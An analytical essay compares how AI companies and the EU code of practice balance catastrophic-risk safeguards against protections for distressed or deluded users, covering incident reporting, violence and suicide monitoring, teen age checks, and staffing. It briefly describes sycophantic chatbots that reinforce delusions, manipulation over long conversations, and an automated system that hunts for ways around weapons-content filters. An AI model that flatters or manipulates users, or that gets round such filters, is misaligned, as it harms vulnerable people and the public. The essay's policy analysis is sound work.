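| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | One of four named systemic risks | Companies must report serious cases |

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. This version took effect on 8 July, and the company's *Risk Report* (2026) from the following month discusses threats including misaligned models, automated AI research, and new biological and chemical weapons. Rules about manipulation are in the company's usage policy, where a new section brings together bans on fake accounts, hidden sponsors and other deceptive campaigns (*2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026).

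In all these company documents, the typical manipulator is a person or organisation using the model against others, so adding "manipulation" to a framework doesn't necessarily protect the person in the conversation.

The EU's code comes closer. Its definition of harmful manipulation mentions influence that builds up over many turns and that people can't reasonably detect, which could describe months with a sycophantic chatbot. But the definition is about targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers, not individual lonely users. The code's section on incidents is more useful, because it requires companies that sign to report cases in which their model's involvement led to a death or to serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. Unlike California's SB 53, the code covers deaths linked to a model that was working as released. These reports could supply some of the data that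 product regulators lack.

OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory. The company has set no risk tiers for it and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for influence campaigns, which involve many accounts and show up only in use. It is less convincing for delusions, because tests with simulated users have already distinguished safer models from more dangerous ones, and a developer can run such tests before anyone is hurt.

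### Work that helps with both

Long conversations are a problem for both kinds of safeguard, since dangerous projects and delusions can develop over many messages. Keeping a model's standards steady throughout a long conversation should help with both, and so should monitoring the conversation as a whole.

OpenAI's recent work on violence shows how far monitoring for violence and for suicide risk can be shared. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that besides making referrals, the company can end chats that are fixated on violence. Detecting such a fixation might protect both the user and the people around them. Referrals are rare, at about one for every five million weekly users, and Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. By contrast, more than a million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning, according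 to the earlier estimate. The two problems can share a detector, but a company can't refer people in distress to outsiders on anything like the same terms. Ending the chat may also be the wrong response to someone planning suicide, even if it is right for someone planning an attack.

Age checks can also serve two purposes. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will stop giving users under 18 practical information about weapons, and Rijo adds that this applies even without any sign of violent intent. A system OpenAI built largely to protect teenagers from harmful content will therefore also make it a little harder for a teenager to hurt somebody else. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which could show how often such measures are applied.

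Testing methods may transfer too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways around the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons. The goal was to match the combined findings of the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to find weaknesses through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Researchers already use models to play users with psychosis or mania, so automated testing could also find bad replies to people in distress. These results would be harder to judge, because clinicians often disagree about whether a reply to a deluded person was good, while a tester can usually tell whether a model has given away dangerous instructions.

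Reducing sycophancy helps less with uplift. It makes a chatbot safer for someone with a delusion and more honest with everybody, but a blunt model can explain a laboratory technique as well as a flattering model can. Beyond protecting vulnerable users, its main value is probably for alignment, since developers who rely on AI for research need models that report bad results frankly.

### Competition for staff and attention

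The two kinds of work compete for machine learning engineers, computing power, places in the release schedule and the attention of senior managers. They compete less for subject experts, because a child psychiatrist can't easily replace a virologist.

Computing power is the easiest of these to see. According to Constantin, OpenAI's compulsory monitoring for its most capable models uses classifiers to check the models' internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word), and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Its 20% overhead takes up capacity that could otherwise improve the free version of ChatGPT, which has responded worse to psychotic messages than the paid version. The monitoring may still be worthwhile, and OpenAI might not have spent the capacity on free users.

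In August OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning intended for released products. Precautions against severe risks may therefore delay better replies to people in distress, if those replies depend on the same training. OpenAI hasn't reported any such delay.

No major developer appears to publish its safety staff or budget by type of harm, so outsiders have to rely on crude indicators, such as the recent posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page. Of nine posts dated from 7 October to 9 November 2026, one mentions teenagers in its title and none mentions mental health. Several of the others concern cybersecurity, misalignment or control of AI systems. But a post about a model's general rules may also cover users in distress, and the number of posts is a poor measure of how many people work on a problem. For example, a count of posts would hardly reflect OpenAI's consultation of more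 than 170 clinicians.

Staff numbers would be more informative, particularly if companies also disclosed which tests can stop a release and how often each one has. Fifty people working on user wellbeing who can't delay a launch may protect users less than five who can.
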